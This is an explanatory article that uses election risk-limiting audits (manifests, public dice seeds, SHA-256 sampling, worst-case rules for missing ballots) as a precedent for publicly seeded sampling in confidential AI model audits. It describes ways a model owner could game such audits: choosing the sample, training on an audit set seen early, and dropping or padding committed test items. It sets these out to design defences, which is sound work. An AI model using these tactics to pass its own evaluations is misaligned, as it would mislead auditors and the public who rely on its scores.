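# Election Risk-Limiting Audits as a Precedent for Publicly Seeded Sampling in AI Model Audits

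## Why both kinds of audit depend on who picks the sample

A risk-limiting audit checks paper ballots after an election. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a stated chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result. Election officials in several US states run these audits by drawing ballots at random and comparing what people read on them with what the machines reported. Auditors of artificial intelligence have a related task. A company that keeps its model secret may claim that the model is accurate or treats two groups of people alike, and cryptographers have built methods that let an outsider check such claims without seeing the model. Both kinds of audit examine a small sample and infer the rest, and the inference holds only if nobody with a stake in the result could choose the sample.

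Ohio's recount of the 2004 presidential election shows what can go wrong when election workers choose the sample. State law required each county to pick 3% of its ballots at random and count them by hand, as Salon explained in *Mixed verdicts in Ohio recount-rigging case* (2007). If the hand count differed from the machine tally, workers had to run a second random test, and if that test also raised questions, the county had to count every ballot by hand. Prosecutors said that two election workers in Cuyahoga County avoided the work of a full count by spending three days behind closed doors picking ballots they knew would match, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Ohio poll workers convicted*. A jury convicted both in January 2007. The case file at Election Law @ Moritz, an archive at Ohio State University, lists a motion for a new trial, the dismissal of the appeals as moot that August,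 and a press report of probation in November. The special prosecutor did not claim that the workers had changed the outcome. In the county's recount, John Kerry gained 17 votes and George Bush lost six, as the blog Election Updates noted.

### How a risk-limiting audit runs

*Risk-Limiting Audits*, Fryklund's Carter Center guide for election observers, describes the usual procedure. The election must use paper ballots, either marked by hand or printed for voters to read before casting. Officials store the ballots so that staff can find any one of them again, and they write a ballot manifest, which lists every container and the number of ballots in it. They name the contest they will audit and the risk limit. Then they produce a random number called a seed, usually by having members of the public roll ten-sided dice, and a published algorithm uses the seed to compute which ballots to fetch.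 Audit workers fetch those ballots and read them by eye. If the sample gives strong enough evidence that the reported winner really won, the audit stops. Otherwise, the workers draw more ballots until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot.

Many voting systems store a cast-vote record, the machine's reading of one ballot. Where officials can trace each record to its own sheet of paper and each sheet to its record, workers can check the machine ballot by ballot. According to *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018), this is the most efficient kind of risk-limiting audit because it needs the fewest ballots when the reported outcome is right. Elsewhere, workers compare the votes in the whole sample with the reported result.

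Philip Stark, the Berkeley statistician who pioneered risk-limiting audits, compares the sample to a few spoonfuls of soup. According to Fryklund, he argues that if the pot is well stirred, a few spoonfuls are enough to judge whether the soup needs salt, whatever the size of the pot. In an audit, choosing the sample with a random seed serves the same purpose as stirring. Without it, the sample shows only what was easiest to reach or what somebody put there.

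### What the risk limit means

The risk limit is the largest chance, fixed in advance, that the audit lets a wrong reported outcome stand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, which Mark Lindeman and Stark wrote in 2012, adds that the limit holds whatever made the outcome wrong: voters' mistakes, bugs, broken equipment or deliberate fraud. With α for the risk limit, the condition is

Pr(the audit stops before a full hand count, given that the reported outcome is wrong) ≤ α.

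*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines the audit by this condition and a second, that the audit never indicates a need to alter a correct outcome. The second condition holds because only a full hand count can overturn a result, so an unlucky sample may create extra work for officials but cannot unseat the rightful winner. An outcome is wrong if a perfectly accurate hand count of the paper would give a different set of winners. Small errors in the totals that leave the winners unchanged do not make an outcome wrong. Neither do ballots that should never have been in the box, which a separate compliance audit has to catch.

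The reported outcome of an election either is or is not what a full count would show, and chance enters a risk-limiting audit only through the draw of the sample. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) make this point in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*. They and Fryklund both warn against the common misreading of a 10% risk limit as a 10% chance that the reported winner is the wrong one.

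A risk limit caps the chance that an audit misses a wrong outcome. The share of results that pass an audit but are wrong also depends on how often reported outcomes are wrong in the first place, which no audit rule can control. Suppose that officials audit 1,000 contests at a 10% risk limit, and that the reported winner is wrong in 10 of them. On average the audits miss at most one of the 10. If they miss one, 991 reported results stand, and about 0.1% of those are wrong. If 900 of the reported winners were wrong instead, the audits could miss an average of 90 at the same risk limit. Those 90 would stand along with the 100 correct results, so nearly half of the 190 results left standing would be wrong.

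This explains the method's odd starting point. "You start by assuming that the answer is wrong," Stark told Colorado Public Radio in *Colorado’s First-In-The-Nation Audit Takes The Next Step Toward More Secure Elections* (2017). Auditors then collect evidence against that assumption and may stop once the evidence is convincing.

### Where the method came from

Hand checks of samples are older than risk limits. In 2009, Hall and colleagues found that 25 states required some kind of hand tally after elections. Most of these laws fixed a percentage (California's long-standing rule was 1% of precincts), and few required officials to count further if the sample showed large errors. Statisticians had meanwhile asked how large a sample must be to have a good chance of containing at least one error if the outcome was wrong. The answer is not much help with hand-marked paper ballots, because people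 and machines will disagree about a few ballots in almost any large sample, and an auditor who finds one discrepancy still needs to know whether to keep counting. In November 2008, Boulder County, Colorado, ran what its adviser called a risk-limiting audit. Hall and colleagues reject that name because the audit had no rule for what to do when an error turned up. They also doubt the assumption about how errors spread that was used to show the sample had a good chance of containing one.

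Stark (2008), in *Conservative statistical post-election audits*, supplied the missing rule for when an audit can stop. He treated the audit as a sequential test, which checks whether the evidence is enough and collects more if it is not. The test keeps the chance of confirming an outcome that a full recount would reverse below a level chosen beforehand.

Stark, Hall and several county officials then tried the approach on four California contests in 2008, two in Marin County and one each in Yolo and Santa Cruz. By their account, these were the first risk-limiting audits anywhere. They set a loose risk limit of 25% because they mainly wanted experience. A school tax in Marin had cleared its two-thirds requirement by only 298 votes, and the team hand counted 4,336 ballots, 74% of the total. For a county-wide Marin measure with a margin of 19.1%, they needed 3,347 of 121,295 ballots, about 3%.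 The audits sampled whole batches of ballots because the voting systems of the day could not match individual records to individual ballot sheets. Hall and colleagues judged the methods too complex for routine use on a large scale.

Colorado passed a law in 2009 that required "risk-limiting audits" by 2014, but the date slipped, and the first coordinated statewide audits took place in November 2017. *Risk-Limiting Audits* (Shein and Brown, 2021), a guide from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, cites a 2020 count of ten states that required or specifically allowed such audits.

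### Auditing a model that stays secret

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its answers. The model owner, who wants the model to pass the audit, usually treats the weights as a trade secret, so outsiders can read a published score but cannot repeat the computation behind it. In a confidential model audit, the owner therefore commits to one particular model and proves that this model reaches a given score on an audit set, the test items used to check it. The score may be accuracy, the share of items the model gets right, or a measure of fairness, which typically compares two rates, such as the approval rates for two groups of applicants.

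*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the two tools with an insurance company whose model approves or refuses claims. The example can be followed by hand if the model is a single secret number. Say the insurer approves claims up to 1,200 dollars and refuses larger ones.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a hidden item, so that its holder can later reveal the item but not change it. The insurer joins its number to a long random string and puts both through a hash function, a public recipe that turns any data into a short code. The insurer then publishes the code. Nobody can practically run the recipe backwards, so the number stays hidden. Without the random string, a rival could hash 1, 2, 3 and so on until the codes matched. Nobody can practically find a second number and string that give the same code either,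 so the insurer can no longer claim that its limit was 2,000 dollars all along. Cryptographers call these two properties hiding and binding.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything about the data beyond what follows from the statement. Suppose that the audit set holds 100 old claims, each with the decision that an expert would have made. The insurer wants to prove that the number behind the published code, applied to these 100 claims, gives the expert's decision at least 90 times. It writes the whole calculation, including the hashing, as a long series of additions and multiplications, and computes a proof that some secret number satisfies every step. The auditor checks the proof with a public procedure and never sees the number. If the statement is true, the check succeeds. An insurer without a suitable number cannot, for practical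 purposes, make it succeed.

Real models have thousands or billions of weights instead of one number, but the structure is the same. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes how to compute the hash of hidden weights inside the proof, which ties the answers to the committed model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used this method for whole evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. In their simplest case, a small network recognises handwritten digits. The owner makes one proof per test image, each carrying the same hash of the weights, and anyone can verify the proofs and count the correct answers. A customer who later doubts which model is answering can ask for a new proof and compare the hashes.

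In 2024, proving one answer from a network with 3,600 weights took 0.3 seconds. One proof for a toy language model with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds, and South and colleagues concluded that proving took too much computation for their system to be used on frontier models.

### What the proof leaves open

Suppose the insurer's archive holds 1,000 old claims, and its model's decisions match the expert's on 700 of them. The insurer knows which 700. If it picks the audit sample itself, it can choose 100 of those claims and give a valid proof that the model decided all 100 correctly, even though the model is wrong on 30% of the archive. If someone else drew 100 claims at random from the archive, the model would get about 70 right, and its chance of getting 90 or more right would be less than one in 100,000.

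Stronger cryptography does not help with this, because the cryptography did not fail. A proof of this kind covers only the arithmetic on the items in the audit set, which are chosen before the arithmetic begins. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, define verifiable testing as proof that a metric comes from the "declared test dataset" and the committed model. Their definition does not cover who declares the dataset or how. South and colleagues concede that their attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The scheme in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) similarly assumes that training data are authentic and excludes any owner who can freely choose or forge them.

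When an auditor chooses the sample in private, everyone else has to trust the choice. The model's owner may suspect a hostile selection, and the public may suspect a friendly one, particularly if the owner pays for the audit. Election officials are in much the same position, since the office that ran the count often runs the audit as well. The auditor also has to keep the sample hidden from the owner long enough to prevent cheating. Luck and colleagues show that an owner who sees the audit set early can prepare a model to pass it.

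Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) come closest to election practice in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. They observe that research on verifiable machine learning has mostly proved that evaluations were computed correctly and has seldom established statistical guarantees about the model. In one of their settings, the owner first fixes the model. A lottery result or a randomness beacon (a public service that issues fresh, signed random values on a schedule) then supplies a seed, and a public program generates the test items from it, so anyone can recompute the audit set. As with the dice in election audits, neither side controls the random number, and it is produced only after what is being checked can no longer change. The paper offers a mathematical framework, not a finished auditing system, and its guarantee applies to generated items, which may not resemble real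 cases well.

For the public draw to carry over to AI model audits, the other parts of the election procedure need counterparts too. The table lists four proposed pairs to test one at a time, and the last column gives a first reason to doubt each.

| Election audit | Model audit | Where the match may strain |
|---|---|---|
| Paper ballot | Test item | A ballot carries the voter's own choice; for a test item somebody has to supply the right answer |
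| Ballot manifest | Committed list of test items | Observers can visit the ballot store; the test items may have to stay secret |
| Reported winner | Claimed score | A winner is right or wrong; a score can be slightly off |
| Hand reading of a ballot | Checked model output | Observers can watch the reading; for a secret model a proof has to replace watching |

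## Ballot manifests and committed lists of test items

A random draw needs a list to draw from. In an election, that list is the ballot manifest, which Fryklund describes as a simple spreadsheet with one row for each batch of ballots in a container. Officials treat the ballots as one continuous sequence, container by container, and use the manifest to find where the ballot at each selected position is stored.

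Suppose a county has 1,000 ballots in three containers.

| Container | Ballots | Numbers in the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1 to 400 |
| 2 | 350 | 401 to 750 |
| 3 | 250 | 751 to 1,000 |

If the number drawn is 712, the ballot comes after the 400 in container 1, so workers open container 2 and count to the 312th ballot (712 − 400 = 312). Every number leads to exactly one ballot, so each ballot has one chance in 1,000 at each draw. Both the lookup and the equal chances depend on the middle column being correct.

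Real manifests are longer, and staff compile them as precincts pack their boxes and postal ballots arrive. Staff also have to choose a batch size. Finding the 87th ballot in a stack of 100 is quicker than finding the 2,038th in a box of 3,000, but hundreds of small stacks are harder to keep track of. Splitting a big box after the vote gives workers another chance to misplace ballots.

### What a wrong count does to the draw

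Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, show how an inaccurate manifest can mislead an audit, using an election of 100 ballots in two boxes. One box holds 49 ballots, all for candidate A, and the other holds 51, all for candidate B. B won, but the machines reported that A did. Suppose the manifest swaps the two box sizes, and auditors choose a box in proportion to its listed size and then take any ballot from it. They choose A's box 51% of the time instead of 49%, so the sample favours A by two points on average, although B won by two. A larger sample does not help, because it only estimates the wrong proportions more precisely.

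Errors in the batch sizes that are about as large as the winning margin can invalidate the risk limit. Boxes as lopsided as these are extreme, but 26% of batches in Connecticut's 2024 presidential vote had a margin 30% away from the statewide margin.

An incomplete list can do similar harm when auditors compare machine records with paper. If the machine's file leaves out four of B's ballots, B's box seems to hold 47, and the reported result is 49 to 47 for A. Auditors who draw from the file will find a matching ballot for each of the 96 records and confirm the wrong winner.

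Comparing the total with the number of voters reveals the four missing ballots, since 100 people voted and the list has 96 entries. It does not reveal the swapped sizes, because 49 and 51 add up to 100 in either order. To catch a swap, somebody has to check each box.

### Counting without the voting machines

If a scanner skips a few ballots in every box, through a fault or tampering, and the manifest takes its counts from that scanner, the skipped ballots have no number and cannot be drawn. Fryklund therefore tells observers to check that the counts come from somewhere other than the voting equipment, since otherwise the equipment "is checking itself". Staff then reconcile the manifest's total with the pollbook, the record of who voted.

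Georgia fell short of this in November 2022, in the first audit for which its counties had to make manifests. Observers from the Carter Center, which published Fryklund's guide, reviewed the training and found that the state had told county officials to upload two files from the voting system, one with every cast-vote record and the other a tabulator log, into the software that prepared the audit. The observers recommended that the state make its manifests independent of tabulator data before the 2024 elections.

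Officials save a lot of labour if they take the manifest's ballot counts from the machine. In Fuller and colleagues' model of audit effort, making the manifest takes 95% to 99% of total audit time in large states at moderate margins. For a California contest with a 3% margin, workers would count about 16.1 million ballots to make the manifest and then read only 263 of them in a ballot-by-ballot comparison.

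The same paper describes a faster method. Workers weigh the boxes or measure the stacks to estimate roughly how many ballots each box holds, without relying on the voting system. If the machine's figure for any box is far from the estimate, something is wrong. Workers then draw some boxes at random, larger ones more often, and count the ballots in them by hand. If every hand count is close to the machine's figure, probably only a small share of the ballots are in badly counted boxes. The risk limit includes the small chance that this conclusion is wrong. In the California example, workers would hand count boxes holding about 21,000 ballots and read 836 ballots in the audit, and the modelled time falls by a factor of about 438. These figures come from simulation, and a real county would have to show that its scales are accurate enough.

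### Errors on record

The documented mistakes are mostly mundane. In November 2020, Georgia hand counted every ballot in the presidential contest, just over five million ballots in 41,881 batches, according to VotingWorks (2020), the non-profit company that assisted the state. Workers in Fulton County probably entered some batches twice because they could not tell whether the software had saved their first entry. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Georgia investigation finds errors in Fulton audit of 2020 election* (2023) reports that they also mistyped some totals and gave some votes to the wrong candidate. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the net effect was roughly 3,000 extra absentee votes for Joe Biden. The audit count was not the certified result, and its overall total was still close to the machine count. A manifest with one line per batch would have made a second entry easier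 to notice.

Gwinnett County had too many ballots for a different reason. Some voters received two-page ballots, and the audit recorded the second page as a blank ballot, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *2020 general election risk limiting audit*. A manifest for multi-page ballots therefore needs a column for pages, and its total may exceed the number of voters without any error. The state reports that the highest error rate in any county was 0.73% and that most counties found no change. Stark (2024) is more critical in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*. He sees no indication of widespread fraud but points out that the two machine counts and the hand tallies differ substantially, even on how many ballots people cast.

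Paper ballots sometimes go missing. *20 Ballots Missing in Key Race That Hinges on 14 Votes* (Political Wire, 2024) quotes a Guardian report that twenty ballots disappeared in a Minnesota precinct in November 2024, probably through human error, and were never counted. Fourteen votes separated the candidates for the district's state house seat.

### Counting a missing ballot as the worst possible ballot

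Workers who look for the 312th ballot in container 2 may find that the box holds only 300. If they skip the missing ballot and draw again, they assume, without knowing, that it resembled the others. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) instead treats the missing ballot as if it had been found and showed whatever would most weaken the case for the reported winner.

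The worst case for a missing ballot depends on the kind of audit. When auditors compare each sampled ballot with its machine record, the worst case is that the record shows a vote for the winner and the paper shows a vote for the loser, so correcting the error cuts the lead by two votes. When they tally the votes in the sample, the missing ballot counts as a valid vote for every losing candidate at once, even if the rules would not let a voter mark that many.

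To see why this is safe, suppose that the 50 ballots missing from container 2 are in container 3, which holds 300 instead of 250. Numbers 701 to 750 now lead to empty places, and the last 50 ballots in container 3 have no number. Each empty place can be paired with one of those ballots, as if a correct list had given the ballot that number. A draw of 712 would then have led to a real ballot, which could not have looked worse for the winner than what the auditors now assume. The evidence for the reported winner is therefore never stronger than it would have been with a correct list. The faulty list may force workers to read more ballots, but it does not raise the chance that they stop too early.

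The rule also gives the correct result in the election with the swapped boxes, provided that workers look for a numbered position. A's box then has 51 listed places but only 49 ballots, so two places are empty and count for B. Drawing all 100 numbers gives B 51 votes to 49, which is the true result. Workers who take any ballot from the box will never notice the shortfall, because they will always find a ballot.

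A list may also be too short overall. In an example from the paper, the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and officials know only that people cast no more than 24,000. The auditors draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and count any number above 22,371 as a worst-case ballot, which happens in about 6.8% of draws. They do not need to know how many ballots are missing or subtract 1,629 votes from the winner's lead before they start. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) had already treated list entries without a matching ballot this way, but it assumed that the list had the right total. Bañuelos and Stark need only an upper limit on the number of ballots cast. The number of registered voters gives a loose limit, and the number of signatures in the pollbook gives a tighter one.

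The upper limit has to be true and reasonably close to the actual number of ballots. If the unlisted ballots could change the winner, as in Minnesota, Bañuelos and Stark suggest a careful investigation and a full check of the manifest by hand. If the manifest lists more ballots than people cast, they suspect ballot-box stuffing or some other serious problem, for which they "do not offer a statistical wooden stake". The rule also cannot detect altered or replaced ballots, so the compliance audit still has to check for them.

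### Fixing test items without showing them

Officials can publish a manifest because box sizes reveal very little. They are more careful with the machine's vote totals for each batch, because auditors who know the totals might try to match them. Before the hand count that followed its December 2022 runoff, Georgia put the manifests and the batch totals into one file and published only the file's hash, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information*. The state later released the file, so anyone could hash it and check that the numbers had not changed.

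Such a list also has to be readable. After the November audit, the state published its batches without naming their counties, and the Carter Center noted that outsiders had no simple way to check whether counties had pulled the right batches. The December file came with a key to the counties.

A single hash of the whole file is enough if the holder plans to release everything. A holder who wants to reveal only the items drawn from a secret test set needs a separate commitment for each item. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) builds its sampling protocol, NoCherry, on a list of such commitments. The insurer with 1,000 old claims could make one as follows.

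For claim number i, it computes the hash h of the file. It then picks a salt s, a fresh random string of 32 bytes, and computes

c = SHA-256(tag ‖ s ‖ h).

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, the bars mean the pieces are joined end to end, and the tag is a fixed label that marks what the code is for. The insurer computes a code this way for each of the 1,000 claims, then signs and publishes the codes in order, along with the total count. If the draw gives 712, the insurer hands over claim 712 and its salt. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with line 712. If they match, this is the claim the insurer fixed before the draw.

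The order matters as much as the codes, because an insurer that could rearrange the lines after the draw would put an easy claim at number 712. Each file should also contain the expert's decision, since otherwise the insurer could leave the claim alone and change the answer counted as correct.

The salt does the same job as the random string in the insurer's commitment to its model. Without it, anyone who guessed the details of a claim could find that claim in the list. The danger is greater for an AI benchmark, a set of test questions used to compare models. If some questions came from public exams, a developer could hash every exam question, find which ones are in the benchmark, and train a model on them. Every item needs its own salt because opening an item reveals its salt. If all 1,000 claims shared one salt, opening claim 712 would let anyone test guesses about the other 999.

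A committed list of test items takes far less work to produce than a paper manifest, because nobody has to count anything by hand. Karamuk and colleagues computed the codes for 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds on a laptop, and each item adds about 67 bytes to the published list. But an observer in a ballot store can see that a box contains paper, and can't tell from a published code whether there is a real claim behind it.

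### Items that the holder does not produce

Suppose the insurer's model decides 70 of 100 drawn claims correctly. The insurer produces those 70 files and five of the others, and says it has lost the remaining 25. If the auditor leaves out the lost files, the score is 70 out of 75, or 93%. If the auditor counts each lost file as a wrong decision, the score stays at 70%, and the insurer gains nothing by losing files.

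This is the rule for missing ballots, applied to a case in which the party that keeps the items may be the one that wants to pass. NoCherry includes it too: a drawn item that the holder does not open fails the audit. The rule also deals with lines that never had a claim behind them. If k of n lines are bad and the auditor draws m of them, the chance of drawing at least one bad line is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

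where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With 1,000 lines and 100 draws, the auditor hits at least one of 50 bad lines more than 99% of the time, at least one of 10 bad lines 65% of the time, and a single bad line 10% of the time. A few empty lines will often escape, but a few empty lines also cannot move the score much.

The rule also penalises honest holders, since a file that was genuinely lost counts against them. The worst case is harder to determine when the claim is about fairness. If the insurer says its model approves two groups of applicants at similar rates, a missing file should count as whichever decision widens the gap. If the applicant's group is recorded only in the missing file, the auditor has to try both groups and keep the less favourable result.

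### A fixed list of the wrong things

The insurer's model agrees with the expert on 700 of the 1,000 claims in the archive. Before publishing anything, the insurer could drop 200 of the 300 claims the model gets wrong and commit to the remaining 800. The hashes would be valid and nobody could change a line afterward, but a fair draw from this list would show that the model is right about 87.5% of the time, compared with 70% for the full archive.

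Karamuk and colleagues state that their guarantees cover only the committed set, and that somebody outside the protocol has to establish that it is the right one. They compare this with financial auditing. Under AS 2315, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a sample likewise supports conclusions only about the list it was drawn from, not about whether that list is complete. An accountant checking whether a company has left debts off its books cannot find out by sampling the recorded debts, and has to start from something that would show the missing ones, such as later payments to suppliers. Karamuk and colleagues also read the standard as treating a selected item as failed if the auditor cannot examine it.

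The pollbook plays this part in elections, because it gives a count of voters that does not come from the ballot boxes. An insurer might have an equivalent in its payment records or in the yearly number of claims it reports to a regulator. If such a record shows 1,000 claims and the list has 800, the auditor can use the worst-case rule, draw from 1 to 1,000 and count every number above 800 as a wrong decision. The average score is then 700 in 1,000, which is exactly right here because the model got all 200 missing claims wrong. If the insurer had dropped claims that the model got right, the rule would have made the model look worse than it is. With a gap this large, an auditor would do better to ask the insurer what happened to the missing claims.

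An outside count also helps against padding, where the insurer adds invented claims that the model is sure to get right. More crudely, the insurer could enter real claims more than once. The salts hide this, because each copy gets a different code, but the sample can reveal it. If the 1,000 lines were really 500 claims, each entered twice, a sample of 100 would include both copies of at least one claim more than 99% of the time. A handful of repeats would probably go unnoticed. Fuller and colleagues use the same arithmetic to test whether several ballots carry the same printed identifier.

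Many AI benchmarks have nothing like a pollbook. A list of 1,000 chemistry questions has no missing items, because there is no complete set of chemistry questions to compare it with. A fair draw from the list can show whether its questions are sound and how well a model answers them. How much those answers show about the model's ability in chemistry depends on how the maintainer chose the questions, and the auditor has to judge that separately.

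## Rolling dice for a seed and computing the sample

Once a manifest or committed list is in place, auditors need to sample positions from it that nobody could predict or choose. In US elections, the seed usually comes from about 20 public dice rolls. A pseudorandom number generator then uses the seed to pick the whole sample. The generator is a published algorithm that turns a seed into a long, random-looking sequence that anyone can recompute.

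### Dice ceremonies

Colorado began its first statewide audit in November 2017 by rolling dice for a 20-digit seed. According to Colorado Public Radio, one hat held the names of people in the room, among them members of the public, election officials from other states and a few computer scientists. Each person whose name was drawn, including Stark, picked a plastic ten-sided die from a second hat and rolled one digit.

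Eight years later the procedure was routine. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) announced a meeting on 17 November that people could attend in Denver or by video link. State rules set the date as the 13th day after the election. Members of the public could roll the dice, one digit at a time, and staff would roll if nobody volunteered. The seed was 54023377576816319259, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025), which also gives the version number of the state's open-source audit software. Ten days before the roll, the department had chosen the contests to audit.

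In California, officials must give at least five days' notice of the dice roll and let people film it. Under the California Regulations (2020), they pick the rollers at random from the members of the public who attend. They may also let staff roll, and may roll the dice themselves if nobody comes. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives one seed, 92657835917072365834. It names the program that computes the sample and points observers to a separate tool on Stark's website for checking the sample.

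In Pennsylvania, the public can watch the dice being rolled but doesn't roll them. In November 2022, state employees rolled 20 dice on a live webcast, according to Votebeat (2022). A year later, staff rolled them one by one and got 45030941235188209407, as Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice* reported. They entered that number into Arlo, a program that selected batches of ballots for the counties to count by hand.

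### How many dice a seed needs

One ten-sided die has ten outcomes, so 20 dice have 10²⁰. Cryptographers express such numbers in bits. A bit is the unpredictability of one fair coin toss, and a seed with 2ᵇ equally likely values has b bits. For 20 dice,

b = log₂(10²⁰) = 20 × 3.32 ≈ 66.

*Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) recommends at least 20 ten-sided dice, or 26 six-sided ones, which give about 67 bits.

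A much shorter seed would be dangerous because the algorithm is public, so anybody could compute every possible sample before the roll. Suppose officials will audit 100 of 1,000 precincts and make the seed with one ten-sided die. On average, about 349 precincts will appear in none of the ten possible samples (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349), and a cheat could alter their results with no risk that the audit would sample them. With two dice there are 100 possible samples. Probably no precinct would escape all of them, but a few would appear in only two or three samples instead of the expected ten, and the cheat would choose those. With 20 dice, a computer that worked through a billion seeds a second would need more than 3,000 years to list every sample. Even a complete list would not help the cheat, because every precinct would appear in almost exactly a tenth of the samples.

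### From the seed to a position in the manifest

Rivest's method needs only the hash function SHA-256. The auditor hashes a line of text made up of the seed, a comma and the number 1, which gives a whole number of up to 78 digits. Replacing the 1 with a 2 gives a second whole number with no visible relation to the first, and the auditor keeps counting up until the audit has enough numbers. Cryptographers call this running the hash function in counter mode.

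To turn a hash into a ballot, the auditor divides it by the number of ballots in the manifest, takes the remainder and adds 1. With 1,000 ballots, the remainder is the last three digits of the hash. Rivest gives two real hashes, ending in 105 and 379, for the seed 107432020578817523419453, which came from a roll of 24 dice. The third line of the table uses an invented hash ending. The last column uses the county from the previous section, with 400, 350 and 250 ballots in its three containers.

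| Text to hash | Hash ends in | Position | Ballot to fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107432020578817523419453,1 | 105 | 106 | Container 1, ballot 106 |
| 107432020578817523419453,2 | 379 | 380 | Container 1, ballot 380 |
| 107432020578817523419453,3 | 711 (invented) | 712 | Container 2, ballot 312 |

The remainders are not exactly equally likely, because SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, and 1,000 does not divide that number exactly. Some positions correspond to one more output than others, but each has roughly 10⁷⁴, so the difference is far too small to matter.

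The same dice give a different sample if an official starts counting at 0 instead of 1, or types a space instead of the comma. Brandão (2021) notes more generally in *Randomness Beacon Applications* that public randomness allows a public check only when combined with a precisely specified procedure. Officials therefore have to publish the whole procedure, including the punctuation, before the roll. Otherwise, whoever fills in the details afterward can choose between samples.

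Anyone with the seed, the sampling procedure and the manifest can confirm that position 712 was in the sample, but not that a worker fetched that ballot rather than its neighbour. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, see no obvious way to check this afterwards, so observers have to be present. A committed list of test items is better than a manifest here, because line 712 holds a code that only the right item and its salt will reproduce.

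### Fixed-size and Bernoulli samples

If auditors simply repeat the calculation, each ballot stays in the pool after a draw and may come up again. Statisticians call this sampling with replacement. In 100 draws from 1,000 ballots, an average of about five draws repeat an earlier ballot. Workers read a repeated ballot only once but count it once for each draw, because the formulas for this kind of sample treat every draw as separate evidence.

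Sampling without replacement takes each ballot at most once. The auditor can skip any position that has already come up and hash again. Rivest also describes a neater method, in which the auditor computes one hash for every ballot in the manifest, sorts the ballots by hash and takes them from the top of the list. If the audit needs more ballots, workers continue down the same list. The two kinds of sampling hardly differ for a small sample but differ a lot for a large one. After 1,000 draws from 1,000 ballots, workers have seen every ballot if they sampled without replacement, but have probably missed about 368 if they sampled with replacement.

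Both methods need the total number of ballots, because the auditor has to know what to divide by or how many ballots to sort. Ottoboni and colleagues avoid this with Bernoulli sampling, which selects each ballot independently with probability p. Poll workers could begin such an audit in each polling place on election night, before anybody has counted the ballots. The sample size varies by chance. With 1,000 ballots and p = 10%, the sample would have 100 ballots on average and would usually have between 81 and 119. For any given sample size, every set of that many ballots is equally likely, so ordinary statistical methods still apply.

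Nobody has to toss a coin 1,000 times. The generator can compute how far to count before the next selected ballot, with the formula

Y = ln U / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number,

where U is a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. Take p = 1%. If U is 0.5, then Y is 69, and the worker counts down to the 69th ballot in the stack and sets it aside. If the next U is 0.9, Y is 11, and the worker takes the 80th ballot. The worker stops when the count runs past the end of the stack. A second pass with its own chance q adds to the sample without spoiling it. Each ballot then has an overall chance of 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), so two passes at 1% amount to one pass at 1.99%.

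Ottoboni and colleagues also list drawbacks. Poll workers are tired when the polls close, no observer can be in every polling place at once, and officials have to set p before they know how close the contest is. Using one seed for the whole state is also risky, because a cheat who knows the seed before workers stack the ballots could arrange a stack so that the selected positions hold the votes they want. Ottoboni and colleagues therefore suggest that each polling place make its own seed after stacking.

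Bernoulli sampling could suit an insurer whose model decides new claims every day, because the list of claims is never finished. The auditor could select each claim with 1% probability as it arrives. But if the insurer already knew the seed, it could work out which claims the auditor would check and have an expert decide them. To prevent this, the insurer would have to commit to each day's decisions before that day's seed is generated, so the auditor would need a fresh seed every day. Holding a dice ceremony every day seems impractical, which is one of the better arguments for taking seeds from a beacon.

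Finding the ballot at a computed position is also slow, since a worker may have to count through hundreds of sheets to reach it. Sridhar and Rivest (2018), in *k-Cut*, suggest cutting the stack like a deck of cards and taking the top ballot. They made 1,680 cuts on stacks of 150 surplus ballots and found that people favour some depths and avoid cuts near the top or bottom, so one cut does not sample uniformly. They calculate that six cuts come very close to uniform and take about 15 seconds, in which a person can count only about 38 ballots. The auditor has to fix the number of cuts beforehand, or the cutter could stop when a convenient ballot was on top. Outsiders cannot recompute the sample, because they cannot repeat a cut.

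### Dice against software, 2006 to 2009

Specialists argued for several years about combining dice with hashing, though the method looks obvious now. According to Cordero (2006), in *Election Audits*, none of the states that required audits in 2006 specified how to make the random selection. Some local officials let software choose, which Cordero thought defeated the purpose of an audit that the public is meant to follow. He, David Wagner and David Dill had proposed physical methods such as dice or lotteries. Some election officials embraced dice, while others feared an association with gambling. Cordero admitted that his group had chosen simpler methods over technically better ones because of how the public would see them.

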